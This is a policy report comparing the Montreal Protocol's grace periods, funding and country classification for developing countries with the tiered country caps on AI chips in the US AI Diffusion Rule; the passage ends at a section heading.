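# Compensation for developing countries in the ozone treaty and country limits on AI chips

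## The ozone treaty and the AI chip rule in outline

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a treaty in which governments agreed to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It gives developing countries later deadlines than rich ones, and a 1990 amendment added a fund, paid for mostly by rich countries, to cover developing countries' agreed costs of complying.

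The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation issued in January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It governed where in the world companies could build up large stocks of the chips that train artificial intelligence. The regulation, whose full title is *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also put countries into three groups. Close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced a cap, and a third group that includes China stayed under a near-total bar. The rule did not provide money to anyone.

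The ozone treaty and the AI chip rule both set limits by country, but only the ozone treaty compensated developing countries for accepting them. Anyone who wants an international limit on AI computing power has to explain why a country with very little of it should agree, and the ozone treaty is an obvious place to look for an answer.

### What the Protocol limits

An ozone-depleting substance is a chemical that carries chlorine or bromine into the stratosphere, where those elements destroy ozone. CFCs are the best known. They were cheap, nonflammable and barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronic parts. Halons, which contain bromine, were used in fire extinguishers.

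The same stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen lets them last for decades in the lower atmosphere, long enough for winds to mix them around the globe. Once they drift high enough, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops. A tonne of CFCs released in Lagos does the same damage as a tonne released in Chicago, so no country can protect the ozone above its territory just by cutting its own emissions.

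Governments cannot measure the leaks from every refrigerator, so the Protocol controls supply. A country's production is the amount it makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and what it uses up as raw material for other chemicals. Recycled material does not count. Its consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports 20 and exports 50 has therefore "consumed" 70, even if none of it has escaped into the air. Because the limits apply to both production and consumption, they restrict how much a country with no chemical plants may import and how much a country that exports most of its output may make.

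The treaty's limits also weight each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage one kilogram does compared with one kilogram of a standard CFC. Halon 1301 has a potential of 10, so each kilogram counts toward a limit as much as ten kilograms of the standard CFC would.

For countries on the earlier timetable, the treaty's current CFC limits start with a freeze at the 1986 level, fall to a quarter of that level from 1994 and reach zero from 1996, except for uses the parties agree are essential. The 1987 text required only a cut by half. The treaty's voting rules allowed the parties to tighten the limits several times afterwards.

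### What the chip rule limited

Training an AI model means running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it that determine its output. Ordinary processors are too slow for this at scale, so developers wire together thousands of chips that do many simple calculations at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The same chips then run the finished model for its users. This report uses one of them, Nvidia's H100, as the unit of comparison. The H100 came out in 2022 and newer chips exist, but according to the think tank IFP, its generation still powers some of the largest AI data centres in the United States.

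BIS gave two reasons for controlling where such chips go. Advanced models could help hostile governments or groups with weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and the United States wanted to keep its technological lead. The second reason has no counterpart in the ozone treaty. The first is also different, because a chip in Nairobi harms nobody merely by running, while a CFC harms everyone once it escapes, whoever owned it. BIS itself listed better medicines, climate modelling and personal tutoring among the benefits AI could bring to poorer countries. It justified limiting sales to countries it did not regard as hostile largely by the risk of diversion, in which chips, or remote access to them, might pass from those countries to someone barred from having them. BIS pointed to reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in places where no control applied.

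The rule works through export licences, which are a government's permission to send a particular controlled item to a particular recipient abroad. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the power to control exports to the president, who exercises it mainly through the Commerce Department. The department keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them, to send them on from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them to someone else within the same foreign country. Officials judge applications under a stated leaning, such as a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority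 for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Act also forbids charging any fee in connection with a licence application, so licensing does not in itself raise money that could be paid out.

Most chips of this class are made in Taiwan, but American law still covers them because the Act applies to foreign persons as well as Americans, and because US controls extend to foreign goods that rely on American technology. A foreign-made item is covered if it contains more than a small share of American content, or if it falls under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. *Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, traces that rule back to 1959, but its use for chips is much more recent. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls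 and China* (2025) describes how BIS widened it in 2020 to cover chips that foreign firms were making for the Chinese company Huawei, and again in later years. The Diffusion Rule replaced a list of destinations with the word "worldwide", so that, on paper, a sale from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Brazil could need US government permission.

A cap also needs a unit, since counting chips would treat a weak one and a strong one alike. The American unit is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS introduced it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after companies had complained that an earlier measure relied on the word "operations" without defining it. In outline:

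TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bit length of each operation)

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip processes. According to specifications collected by Lockwood, a writer on supercomputer hardware, the H100 can do at most 1,978.9 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,830 TPP. On 16-bit numbers it can do half as many, 989.4 trillion a second, and 989.4 × 16 is again about 15,830. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a chip does not score higher just because its maker quotes its speed on shorter, less precise numbers.

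The Diffusion Rule required a licence for any chip of 4,800 TPP or more, and for some weaker chips with high performance for their size. The H100 has more than three times that TPP. TPP can be added across chips, so a hall with 1,000 H100s holds about 15.8 million TPP, and any mix of other chips with the same total counts as 1,000 "H100-equivalents". This gives regulators a single quantity to ration across different chips, roughly as ozone-depleting potential does across different chemicals. TPP is a rough measure because it covers arithmetic but not memory. Nvidia's H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, has the same TPP but runs finished models better.

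The two systems also treat finished goods differently. The Protocol's limits exclude chemicals already inside a manufactured product, so exporting a refrigerator does not count as exporting the CFCs in its pipes. American chip controls still apply after a chip is installed in a server. BIS defended this in 2023 by arguing that exporters could otherwise avoid the controls by shipping chips inside larger machines.

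### A treaty with votes and a regulation without them

The Protocol binds states that choose to join it. They report their figures every year and can leave. To tighten the limits on a chemical already listed, the parties first seek consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, if it includes a majority of the Article 5 parties (the developing countries to which the treaty allows later deadlines and financial help) and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify for itself.

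*The London Amendment* (1990), published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), introduced this double majority, after which neither group could outvote the other. It replaced a condition in the 1987 text that the countries voting in favour represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. That condition gave most of the weight to the heavy users, which in the 1980s were mainly rich countries.

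The countries that the Diffusion Rule capped had nothing like this. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, a form of US regulation that takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. Foreign governments could submit comments until 15 May 2025, as could any chip company or private citizen. They had no vote on the first allocations and would have had none on later ones, which BIS planned to review every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. They also had no way to hold the US government to an allocation once it was published. The US government could withdraw the allocations by regulation, and it later set them aside with a press release.

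The two systems also differ in what they require of a country. The Protocol obliges each party to stop using ozone-depleting substances, so a party has to pass laws, issue quotas, convert or close its own factories and answer for the result. The Diffusion Rule limited how many AI chips a country could be sold, and its duties fell on the companies that exported or held the chips. Kenya, for example, could not have broken its cap, because it had never agreed to keep to one. BIS would have stopped approving licences once the cap was reached. In principle, such a country could still make its own chips or buy them from a supplier outside American control, but both options were limited. Few countries can make such chips, and the Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's rival Ascend chips would violate US export controls.

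The contrast is not perfectly clean, because the ozone treaty also restricts sales. The London text bans trade in the main controlled chemicals with states that stay outside the treaty. The distinction still matters a good deal for compensation. When a country takes on an obligation, the cost of carrying it out can be calculated, and the country can hold back until the money arrives. The London text comes close to allowing this, since it makes developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations depend on whether they actually receive the financial help and technology. A seller that only limits its own sales does not need the buyer's consent, so it has much less reason to pay for it.

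### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol. |
| 27–29 June 1990 | The parties, meeting in London, agree on the Multilateral Fund and the double majority. |
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect. It appears in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, two days later. |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the Rule. |
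| 19 November 2026 | A new BIS rule formally rescinds most of it. |

The May 2025 announcement came two days before exporters would have had to comply. According to the research firm Kharon, the department's complaints about the Rule included the harm to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status". For the next eighteen months, the Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations while officials acted as if it no longer existed. In May 2026, GAO found that it was still legally in effect.

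The rule that ended the country caps on AI chips deals mainly with Chinese companies' remote access to chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also kept parts of the old framework, including the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. That reach could still be used to impose new caps on foreign-made chips.

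Nobody enforced the Diffusion Rule, so it has no results to compare with the Protocol's. But its text is complete, with groups, quantities, dates and conditions, which is enough to compare the two schemes term by term. Developing countries accepted limits under the Protocol in return for extra time, a continuing supply in the meantime, money for their costs and a vote on later changes. Could rules on AI computing power offer them anything similar?

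## How each system sorts countries

The ozone treaty uses a numerical threshold and a list to decide which countries count as developing. The Diffusion Rule used only lists, and a country's poverty did not affect which list it was on.

### The Article 5 test

UNEP's *Article 5*, the amended treaty text, lets some parties delay their compliance in order to meet their "basic domestic needs". To qualify, a party must be a developing country, and its yearly consumption of the chemicals in Annex A must be below 0.3 kilograms per person. These are the CFCs and halons that the treaty controlled first, and the delay for them is ten years.

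The figure is a country's annual consumption, as the treaty defines it, weighted by ozone-depleting potential and divided by population. A country of ten million people is below the threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person if its weighted total is under 3,000 tonnes a year. Halon 1301 counts tenfold, so 300 tonnes of it would bring that country to the threshold even if it used no CFCs. An Article 5 party also may not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person before its deadlines arrive. A separate ceiling of 0.2 kilograms per person covers the Annex B chemicals, which the parties added in London.

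The treaty does not define "developing country". The parties drew up a list at their first meeting, in 1989, and included China. In 1992 they noted a working group's advice not to adopt criteria for future cases. UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023) quotes that decision, IV/7, under which the parties consider each country's application individually. The parties therefore make a collective political judgement about which countries count as developing, and only the consumption figure is a matter of calculation.

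UNEP's *Decision V/4* (1993) placed Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates outside Article 5 because each used more than 0.3 kilograms per person. It also moved Malta and Bahrain into Article 5. The parties agreed to revise the classification if new figures warranted it, and countries had until 1 January 1999 to fall below the limit. FindLaw's *Appendix E to Subpart A of Part 82* (2025), which reproduces US regulations, lists the Article 5 countries as of March 2014. The list includes all of the six except Cyprus, which had given up developing-country status.

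Every party has since had to give up the Annex A chemicals, so the threshold for consuming them no longer separates countries, and only the list still does.

A country leaves the Article 5 list by asking to be removed. Malta, Cyprus, Croatia, Romania and Slovenia have all done so, and all five are now in the European Union. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, found no case before 2023 of one country nominating another for removal. Countries are not removed automatically when they grow rich. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are among the 147 Article 5 parties that UNEP lists, out of 198 parties to the treaty. Saudi Arabia and the UAE keep the later deadlines but do not ask the Multilateral Fund for money.

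### The dispute over China

The United States made the only attempt to reclassify a country against its will. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 had extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement chemicals that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. Before ratifying the amendment, the US Senate voted 96–0 to declare that China is not a developing country and that UN bodies should stop treating it as one, according to Cooling Post's *US seeks to end China's developing country status*. The US government then submitted a draft decision on China's status at the parties' meeting in Nairobi in October 2023. Had it passed, China would have lost its eligibility for the Fund and faced earlier deadlines, according to *Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (MOP35)* (2023) by the observer group SilverLining.

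According to UNEP's official report of the meeting, the US representative said that China had become the world's second-largest economy since the parties drew up their first list. He said it was also the largest producer and consumer of the controlled chemicals and had leading companies in the industries that use them. He read decision IV/7 as requiring the parties to consider cases one at a time, and he presented China as one such case.

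China's representative first objected to the procedure. She said that the United States had consulted nobody, that the country concerned had initiated every earlier change of status, and that for one state to change another's status violated its sovereignty. She then defended the status itself, saying that it rested on historical responsibility and that China's emissions, in total and per person, had been far smaller than those of developed countries. She added that a few economic indicators could not settle the question, and that China was still well behind on a wider range of data.

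Other delegations mostly argued about whether to discuss the matter. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023), Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau insisted that only a state itself could ask to change groups. Kuwait, one of the group's rich members, wanted the parties to look at more than economic growth. Australia and Canada defended the United States' right to put an item on the agenda but did not endorse the proposal. Japan came closest to the substance by saying that the financial mechanism should take account of changes in countries' economic standing. UNEP also records that one delegate warned that many other developing countries would face the same challenge later.

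Of the 198 parties, 147 are Article 5 parties, so even a simple majority of all parties would need votes from at least 49 of them. Each would be voting for a precedent that might one day apply to itself.

The United States cited current figures and China cited historical ones, and the parties had no agreed way to choose between them because they had declined to adopt criteria in 1992. The American case also had an obvious gap, since the proposal did not change the status of Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which are richer per person than China. But China's appeal to history is a better argument for a later deadline than for funding. A country that did little of the damage has a fair claim to more time, but it is less clear why that should oblige others to pay the costs of the world's second-largest economy.

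The co-chair put the item in square brackets and added a footnote that its inclusion awaited informal talks, and the delegates moved on without debating its merits. They had spent about two hours on an agenda they usually adopt in minutes. UNEP's report records no further plenary discussion. Most participants expected not to return to the subject "for a long time", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). China kept its deadlines and its eligibility. Congress then extended the demand to all treaties in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Forcing the UN's Hand on China* (2024), an advocacy paper that favours reclassification.

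The parties had already found a quieter way to treat developing countries differently from one another, by dividing the group without expelling anyone. During the HFC negotiations of 2016, Down To Earth's *Countries close to agreeing on a dual baseline for HFC phase down* described a plan for two sets of developing countries, one of them led by China. The amended Article 5 contains two HFC timetables. China and most others had to freeze their consumption in 2024, while India, Pakistan and the Gulf states, among others, have until 2028. All of them remain Article 5 parties, so none had to accept that it was no longer a developing country.

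### Who was in which tier

The Diffusion Rule had no test for a country to pass. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), an analysis by a US law firm, gives the lists:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 named allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.
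- Tier 3 was Macau and the countries in "group D:5", the part of the US export regulations that lists countries under an American arms embargo. Perkins Coie names 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from a Washington think tank, also counts Myanmar.
- Tier 2 was every other country in the world.

The Rule sorted companies as well as countries. If a buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a Tier 3 country, BIS would presume against granting a licence wherever the chips were going, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Nairobi had no better chance than one in Shanghai. The ozone limits apply regardless of ownership, so a foreign-owned refrigerator factory in Thailand counts against Thailand's allowance.

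CSIS infers the criteria for Tier 1 from the list of countries in it, which fall into three overlapping groups: the English-speaking countries that share intelligence with the United States, close Western and NATO allies, and countries that matter to the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. NATO membership alone was not enough, because Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece and Portugal are all members and none was in Tier 1. CSIS infers that Washington also had an unofficial requirement that partners have export controls similar to its own, and the officials and the will to enforce them.

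CSIS's explanation is plausible, but it is a reconstruction. A government in 1993 could calculate its consumption per person and see how far it was from the Article 5 limit, whereas Poland had no comparable figure to aim for under the AI chip limits.

The chip limits were not based on income, need or population. Every Tier 2 country had the same basic cap, whether it had a billion people or a hundred thousand. The ozone test is based on use per person, so a large country may use more in total than a small one before it fails the test.

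### Ten countries under both systems

The ozone groups in the table come from the 2014 membership list, and the tiers come from Perkins Coie. The last column is based on CSIS's account of why countries were placed where they were.

| Country | Ozone treaty | Chip rule | Likely reason for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Article 5 | Tier 2 | Close US ties, but a history of nonalignment |
| Brazil | Article 5 | Tier 2 | On neither named list |
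| Kenya | Article 5 | Tier 2 | On neither named list |
| Singapore | Article 5 (outside it in 1993) | Tier 2 | Diversion risk in Southeast Asia |
| UAE | Article 5 (outside it in 1993) | Tier 2 | Outside Western intelligence-sharing |
| Switzerland | Non-Article 5 | Tier 2 | Neutrality |
| Poland | Non-Article 5 | Tier 2 | Diversion risk in Eastern Europe |
| China | Article 5 | Tier 3 | US arms embargo |
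| Haiti | Article 5 | Tier 3 | US arms embargo |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Article 5 | Tier 3 | US arms embargo |

The Diffusion Rule put Switzerland, one of the richest countries in the world, in Tier 2, under the same basic cap as Kenya. Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which are among the poorest, were in Tier 3 with China. The ozone treaty gives these two poor countries extra time and lets them apply for money, but the Diffusion Rule excluded them from the exception that let buyers elsewhere order a modest number of chips without a licence.

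South Korea was the only Tier 1 country on the 2014 list of Article 5 parties, so the ozone treaty treated it as a developing country while the chip rule placed it in the most favored group. Belarus is in the opposite position, as a non-Article 5 party under the treaty and a Tier 3 country under the rule.

Neither system sorts countries accurately by wealth, and they go wrong in opposite directions. The Protocol's outdated list gives some rich countries more time than they need, which at worst slows their cuts or, if they ask for funding, wastes money. The chip tiers withheld chips from countries that had few to begin with.

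### Were the tiers a form of differentiated responsibility?

A defender of the tiers might justify them with a principle from environmental law, "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all states share a duty to protect something they all depend on, but each state's obligations depend on how much it contributed to the problem and what it can afford. The Rio Declaration made the wording standard in 1992, five years after governments signed the Protocol, but the idea was already part of the ozone bargain, and China's representative relied on it in Nairobi.

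The Article 5 test uses low consumption of ozone-depleting substances per person as a rough measure of how little a country contributed to the damage, and "developing country" status as a rough measure of how little it can pay. All parties had to give up CFCs, but Article 5 parties did so later.

The tiers lack nearly all of this. They contained no common duty, since the capped countries had promised nothing. They took no account of what a country could afford, and they came with no help. They also reversed the ozone treaty's order, in which the heaviest users cut first, by letting the heaviest users of AI chips keep buying almost freely. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the United States has more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity and that Tier 1 as a whole has more than three quarters. American companies using the Diffusion Rule's worldwide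 authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home, but this requirement did not limit how much they could build.

The tiers were not meant to converge either. CSIS describes their aim as keeping Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI, whereas the ozone treaty's grace period gave an advantage to countries that had fallen behind. The tiers follow the principle only in treating countries differently, as most export controls do.

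A better defence, which does not need the environmental vocabulary, is that BIS was trying to keep chips away from particular users, so it had reason to sort countries by the chance that chips would leak from them. Income is a poor guide to that chance. Malaysia is much poorer than Switzerland, but Washington was worried about the data-centre business there. CSIS reports that Malaysia's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, and that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of it. A rule that gave developing countries easier access because they were developing would have loosened controls most in places like this. CSIS also reads the caps as an admission that the United States could not inspect every data centre. Limiting the number of chips outside its closest allies would reduce the number that could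 leak.

That is a sound principle for a security rule, and it explains the treatment of Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE. It fits less well for Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which were in Tier 3 because they were on a list of countries under arms embargoes. Weak government and armed groups may well make a country a bad place to send valuable chips, but an arms embargo doesn't measure how likely a university there is to pass them on to China. The bar arguably does such countries very little harm, since nobody was planning large data centres in Haiti, but CSIS argues that telling a country it may not try is quite different from telling it that it was never going to win.

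A country can pass a need test and fail a security test, or the reverse. The ozone treaty could rely on something like a need test alone because nobody saw a security risk in a country like Haiti having refrigerants. An agreement on AI chips would have to apply both tests, and its negotiators would have to decide what they could offer a poor country that fails the security test.

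## What the grace period allowed

Developing countries got extra time before anyone promised them a fund. The treaty's 1987 text, which UNEP reproduces, let developing countries covered by Article 5 meet each limit ten years late. Its only financial commitment was that governments would "facilitate" aid, credits and similar support. The treaty then required countries to cut CFCs by half. In 1990 the parties replaced that target with a complete phase-out, by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. In 1992 they brought the developed countries' deadline forward to 1996, according to the US science agency NOAA. They left the 2010 deadline unchanged, so the gap between the two grew from ten years to fourteen.

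### Two timetables for CFCs

The dates in the table come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A*. The Secretariat is the UN office that services the treaty and collects countries' figures.

| Limit on CFCs | Non-Article 5 parties | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at the base level | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50% cut | No such step | January 2005 |
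| 75% cut | January 1994 | No such step |
| 85% cut | No such step | January 2007 |
| Zero, except for essential uses | January 1996 | January 2010 |

Article 5 parties started later and had longer to get from the freeze to full phase-out, ten and a half years compared with six and a half for other parties.

An Article 5 party's cuts start from its baseline, which is the lower of two figures: its average yearly consumption in 1995–97, and 0.3 kilograms per person. For a country of 50 million people, the second figure is 50 million × 0.3 kilograms, or 15,000 tonnes a year. Suppose this country used 5,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1995, 6,000 in 1996 and 7,000 in 1997, and no halons. Its average is 6,000 tonnes, well under 15,000, so 6,000 is its baseline. Its limits are then:

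- 15,000 tonnes a year until the middle of 1999
- 6,000 tonnes a year from July 1999
- 3,000 tonnes a year from 2005
- 900 tonnes a year from 2007
- zero from 2010

Between the freeze and the end of 2009 these limits add up to 41,700 tonnes, or about seven years of use at the baseline rate.

This country was already using 7,000 tonnes in 1997, so the freeze requires it to cut its use by a seventh to get back to its own average. The formula also gave countries a perverse incentive to use more. Governments chose the base years in 1987, eight years before the first of them began, and every extra tonne a country used in one of those years raised its later limit by a third of a tonne, up to the ceiling.

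Few countries came near the limit. Article 5 parties as a group used about 0.03 kilograms of CFCs per person in 1997, a tenth of what the treaty allowed, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Brunei used 0.29, almost the limit, but Brazil used 0.06 and Bangladesh 0.01.

### Keeping the supply open

The grace period let Article 5 parties go on using CFCs, but that was little help to a country that could not buy any. In 1986 these parties made about 56,000 tonnes and used 131,000, so more than half of their supply came from countries that were about to close their CFC factories.

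The treaty let producing countries exceed their production limits, but not their consumption limits, to meet the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties. Only the production limit had to be loosened, because a factory in France that exports everything it makes adds nothing to French consumption as the treaty defines it, but its output still counts toward France's production limit.

The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* set this allowance at 10% of a country's 1986 output, rising to 15% once the 50% cut took effect. After the parties moved the phase-out forward, the 15% allowance ran from 1996 to July 2000, according to a summary table in *the montreal protocol summary of*, posted by dramarnathgiri (2013). From then on, each producer could make no more for this purpose than its 1995–97 average. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2A* shows the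 limit falling to 80% of that average from 2003, 50% from 2005, 15% from 2007 and zero from 2010. The last three steps match the buyers' limits, so permitted supply fell along with permitted demand.

The allowance was 15% of the roughly one million tonnes of CFCs that non-Article 5 parties had made in 1986. That came to about 150,000 tonnes, more than all Article 5 parties together used in 1997. Article 5 parties did not need most of it. Factories in non-Article 5 countries made less than 48,000 tonnes in 1997, almost a third of it in Russia, which had not yet stopped using CFCs itself. Most of the remaining supply came from Article 5 parties' own factories, whose output nearly doubled between 1986 and 1997, to 110,000 tonnes. This growth made the supply more secure but left more production capacity to close before 2010.

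The London text of 1990 added a right of complaint in case the allowance was not enough. This right appears in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990) and is now paragraph 4 of Article 5. If an Article 5 party could not get an adequate supply at any time before its limits began to apply, it could notify the Secretariat. The Secretariat had to send the notice to the parties at once, and they had to consider it at their next meeting and decide on "appropriate action".

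The clause entitled a small importer to a hearing before all the parties, under the same voting procedure that governs the Fund. It did not oblige any company to sell or any government to order a sale. A Tier 2 country that ran short of chips under the Diffusion Rule would have had to ask the US government, which had set the cap.

### What happened during the delay

CFC consumption in Article 5 countries rose by only 7% between 1986 and 1997, from 131,000 tonnes to 140,000. In the other countries it fell by 97%, from 918,000 tonnes to 24,000. Developing countries' share of world CFC use therefore rose from about an eighth to more than five sixths.

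Changes in use varied widely by country. Bangladesh's use grew almost fivefold, from 177 tonnes to 832, while Algeria's fell by 73%. Many governments also began cutting use long before they had to. By 1997, 87 Article 5 countries had drawn up plans to phase out ozone-depleting substances, and projects paid for by the Fund had removed some 20,000 tonnes a year, according to UNEP's *Ten years of the Protocol* (1997). edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* reported that the Fund had paid out about $900 million to more than 110 countries by the time the freeze began in 1999.

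Brazil and Malaysia used the time differently. Brazil's baseline, calculated from the UN figures reprinted in IndexMundi's *Consumption of all Ozone-Depleting Substances in ODP metric tons*, was about 10,500 tonnes. It used 11,600 tonnes in 1999, the year the freeze began, then cut its use to 3,000 by 2002. Malaysia's use peaked in 1994 and had fallen to 2,000 tonnes by 1999, below its baseline of about 3,300, according to IndexMundi. By 2002, both countries were below the 2005 limit.

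Some countries missed the freeze, and in 2002 the parties found several in breach, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Libya. Bangladesh had a worse version of the imaginary country's problem described above. Its use had risen so fast that by the end of the base years it was using far more than the average for those years. The amounts involved were mostly small by world standards, and the parties kept the end date. By 2011 developing countries had cut their use of all ozone-depleting substances by more than 87% and had almost entirely given up CFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012).

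The delay caused more trouble in the countries that had already phased out CFCs. Air conditioners in their cars and buildings still needed CFC refills, while factories elsewhere were legally making more than 100,000 tonnes a year for developing countries, at much lower prices. Recycled CFCs stayed legal and are chemically the same as new ones, so some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled. Others declared cargo as in transit to a developing country and sold it on the way.

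Estimates of CFC smuggling into the United States in the mid-1990s ranged from 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. Even the higher figure is only about 7% of what the country had used in 1986, so smuggling slowed the phase-out there but did not come close to reversing it. Some of the smuggled CFCs came from Russia, which had no grace period and had missed its own deadline, so the grace period did not account for all of the smuggling.

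In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports, which lets officials compare one country's records with another's. The comparison is still incomplete. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) reports that, for 2024, exporting countries named the destination of 99% of their shipments by weight, but importing countries named the source of only 72%. The Ozone Secretariat also reports that the parties discussed further measures against illegal trade in November 2026 but could not agree on any.

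BIS faced the same difficulty with diversion, because a chip that is legal in Malaysia but barred in China is worth more in China. A smuggled chip is probably a more serious loss than a smuggled cylinder of refrigerant, because the chip can work for years while the refrigerant is soon used up.

### HCFCs and a country under sanctions

The parties used the delay again for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to ozone. The first schedule gave developing countries until 2040, twenty years longer than developed ones, according to SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*, but the parties later shortened the delay. Under the present Article 5, published by UNEP, developing countries froze their use in 2013 at a baseline equal to the average of 2009 and 2010. They had to be 67.5% below that baseline by 2025 and must reach zero in 2030,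 except that for the next ten years they may use an average of 2.5% of the baseline a year, mainly to service old equipment.

Overall use stood at 35.9% of the baseline in the latest figures available in July 2026, and the Fund's staff expected the 2025 limit of 32.5% to hold, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). The report also describes how North Korea, an Article 5 party, exceeded its HCFC commitments in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and how the parties suspended HCFC trade with it in 2025, the first time they had used that penalty.

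North Korea answered that UN Security Council sanctions had cut off the technical and financial help it needed to comply. The two UN agencies that had worked there confirmed that their projects had stopped because of the sanctions. The ozone treaty has no security test of its own, but the sanctions in effect imposed one. North Korea was still bound by its obligations after losing the assistance meant to make them bearable. A chip agreement that applied both a need test and a security test could regularly produce such cases.

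### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment requires a deep cut in HFCs rather than a complete phase-out, on the two Article 5 timetables. Ten countries in the Middle East and South Asia form Group 2, which has the later timetable, and all other Article 5 countries form Group 1. Some alternatives to HFCs work less well in very hot places, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and negotiators expected better ones to take time.

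| Limit on HFCs | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base years | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Freeze | 2024 | 2028 |
| 10% cut | 2029 | 2032 |
| 20% cut | No such step | 2037 |
| 30% cut | 2035 | 2042 |
| 50% cut | 2040 | No such step |
| 80% cut | 2045 | No such step |
| 85% cut | No such step | 2047 |

Non-Article 5 parties began cutting in 2019 and must reach an 85% cut by 2036. The baseline for Article 5 parties is also looser than it was for CFCs. It equals a party's average HFC use in the base years plus 65% of its old HCFC baseline, which leaves room for equipment still switching from HCFCs to HFCs.

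By 18 November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that HFC use in Article 5 countries has been falling since 2023. By late August 2026, 103 Article 5 parties had sent in figures for 2025, and only Mali, Mongolia and Samoa were over their HFC limits.

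Mali was the furthest over its limit, at 1.57 million tonnes against 0.4 million, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Its government says the original baseline was wrong because it could not afford a survey at the time, and it asked for a baseline nearly four times as high. The compliance committee wanted better documents first. Even the higher baseline would have left Mali slightly over its limit. Other apparent breaches disappeared when governments corrected their records. Uganda, for example, first reported 94,318 tonnes for 2024, more than twice its limit, and then revised the figure to 35,728, which was under the limit.

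The first targets were also fairly easy to meet. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, says that 82% of the national plans so far let HFC use keep growing until at least 2029, despite the freeze. It blames this for leaving much of the amendment's potential unused. The choice of base years has again rewarded high use. According to EIA (2026), the United Arab Emirates, a Group 2 country, reported 149 million tonnes for 2024, over 20% more than India and Brazil combined. Whatever the reason for that figure, 2024 is one of the three years that will set the country's limits until 2047 and beyond.

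### Why the delay cost so little

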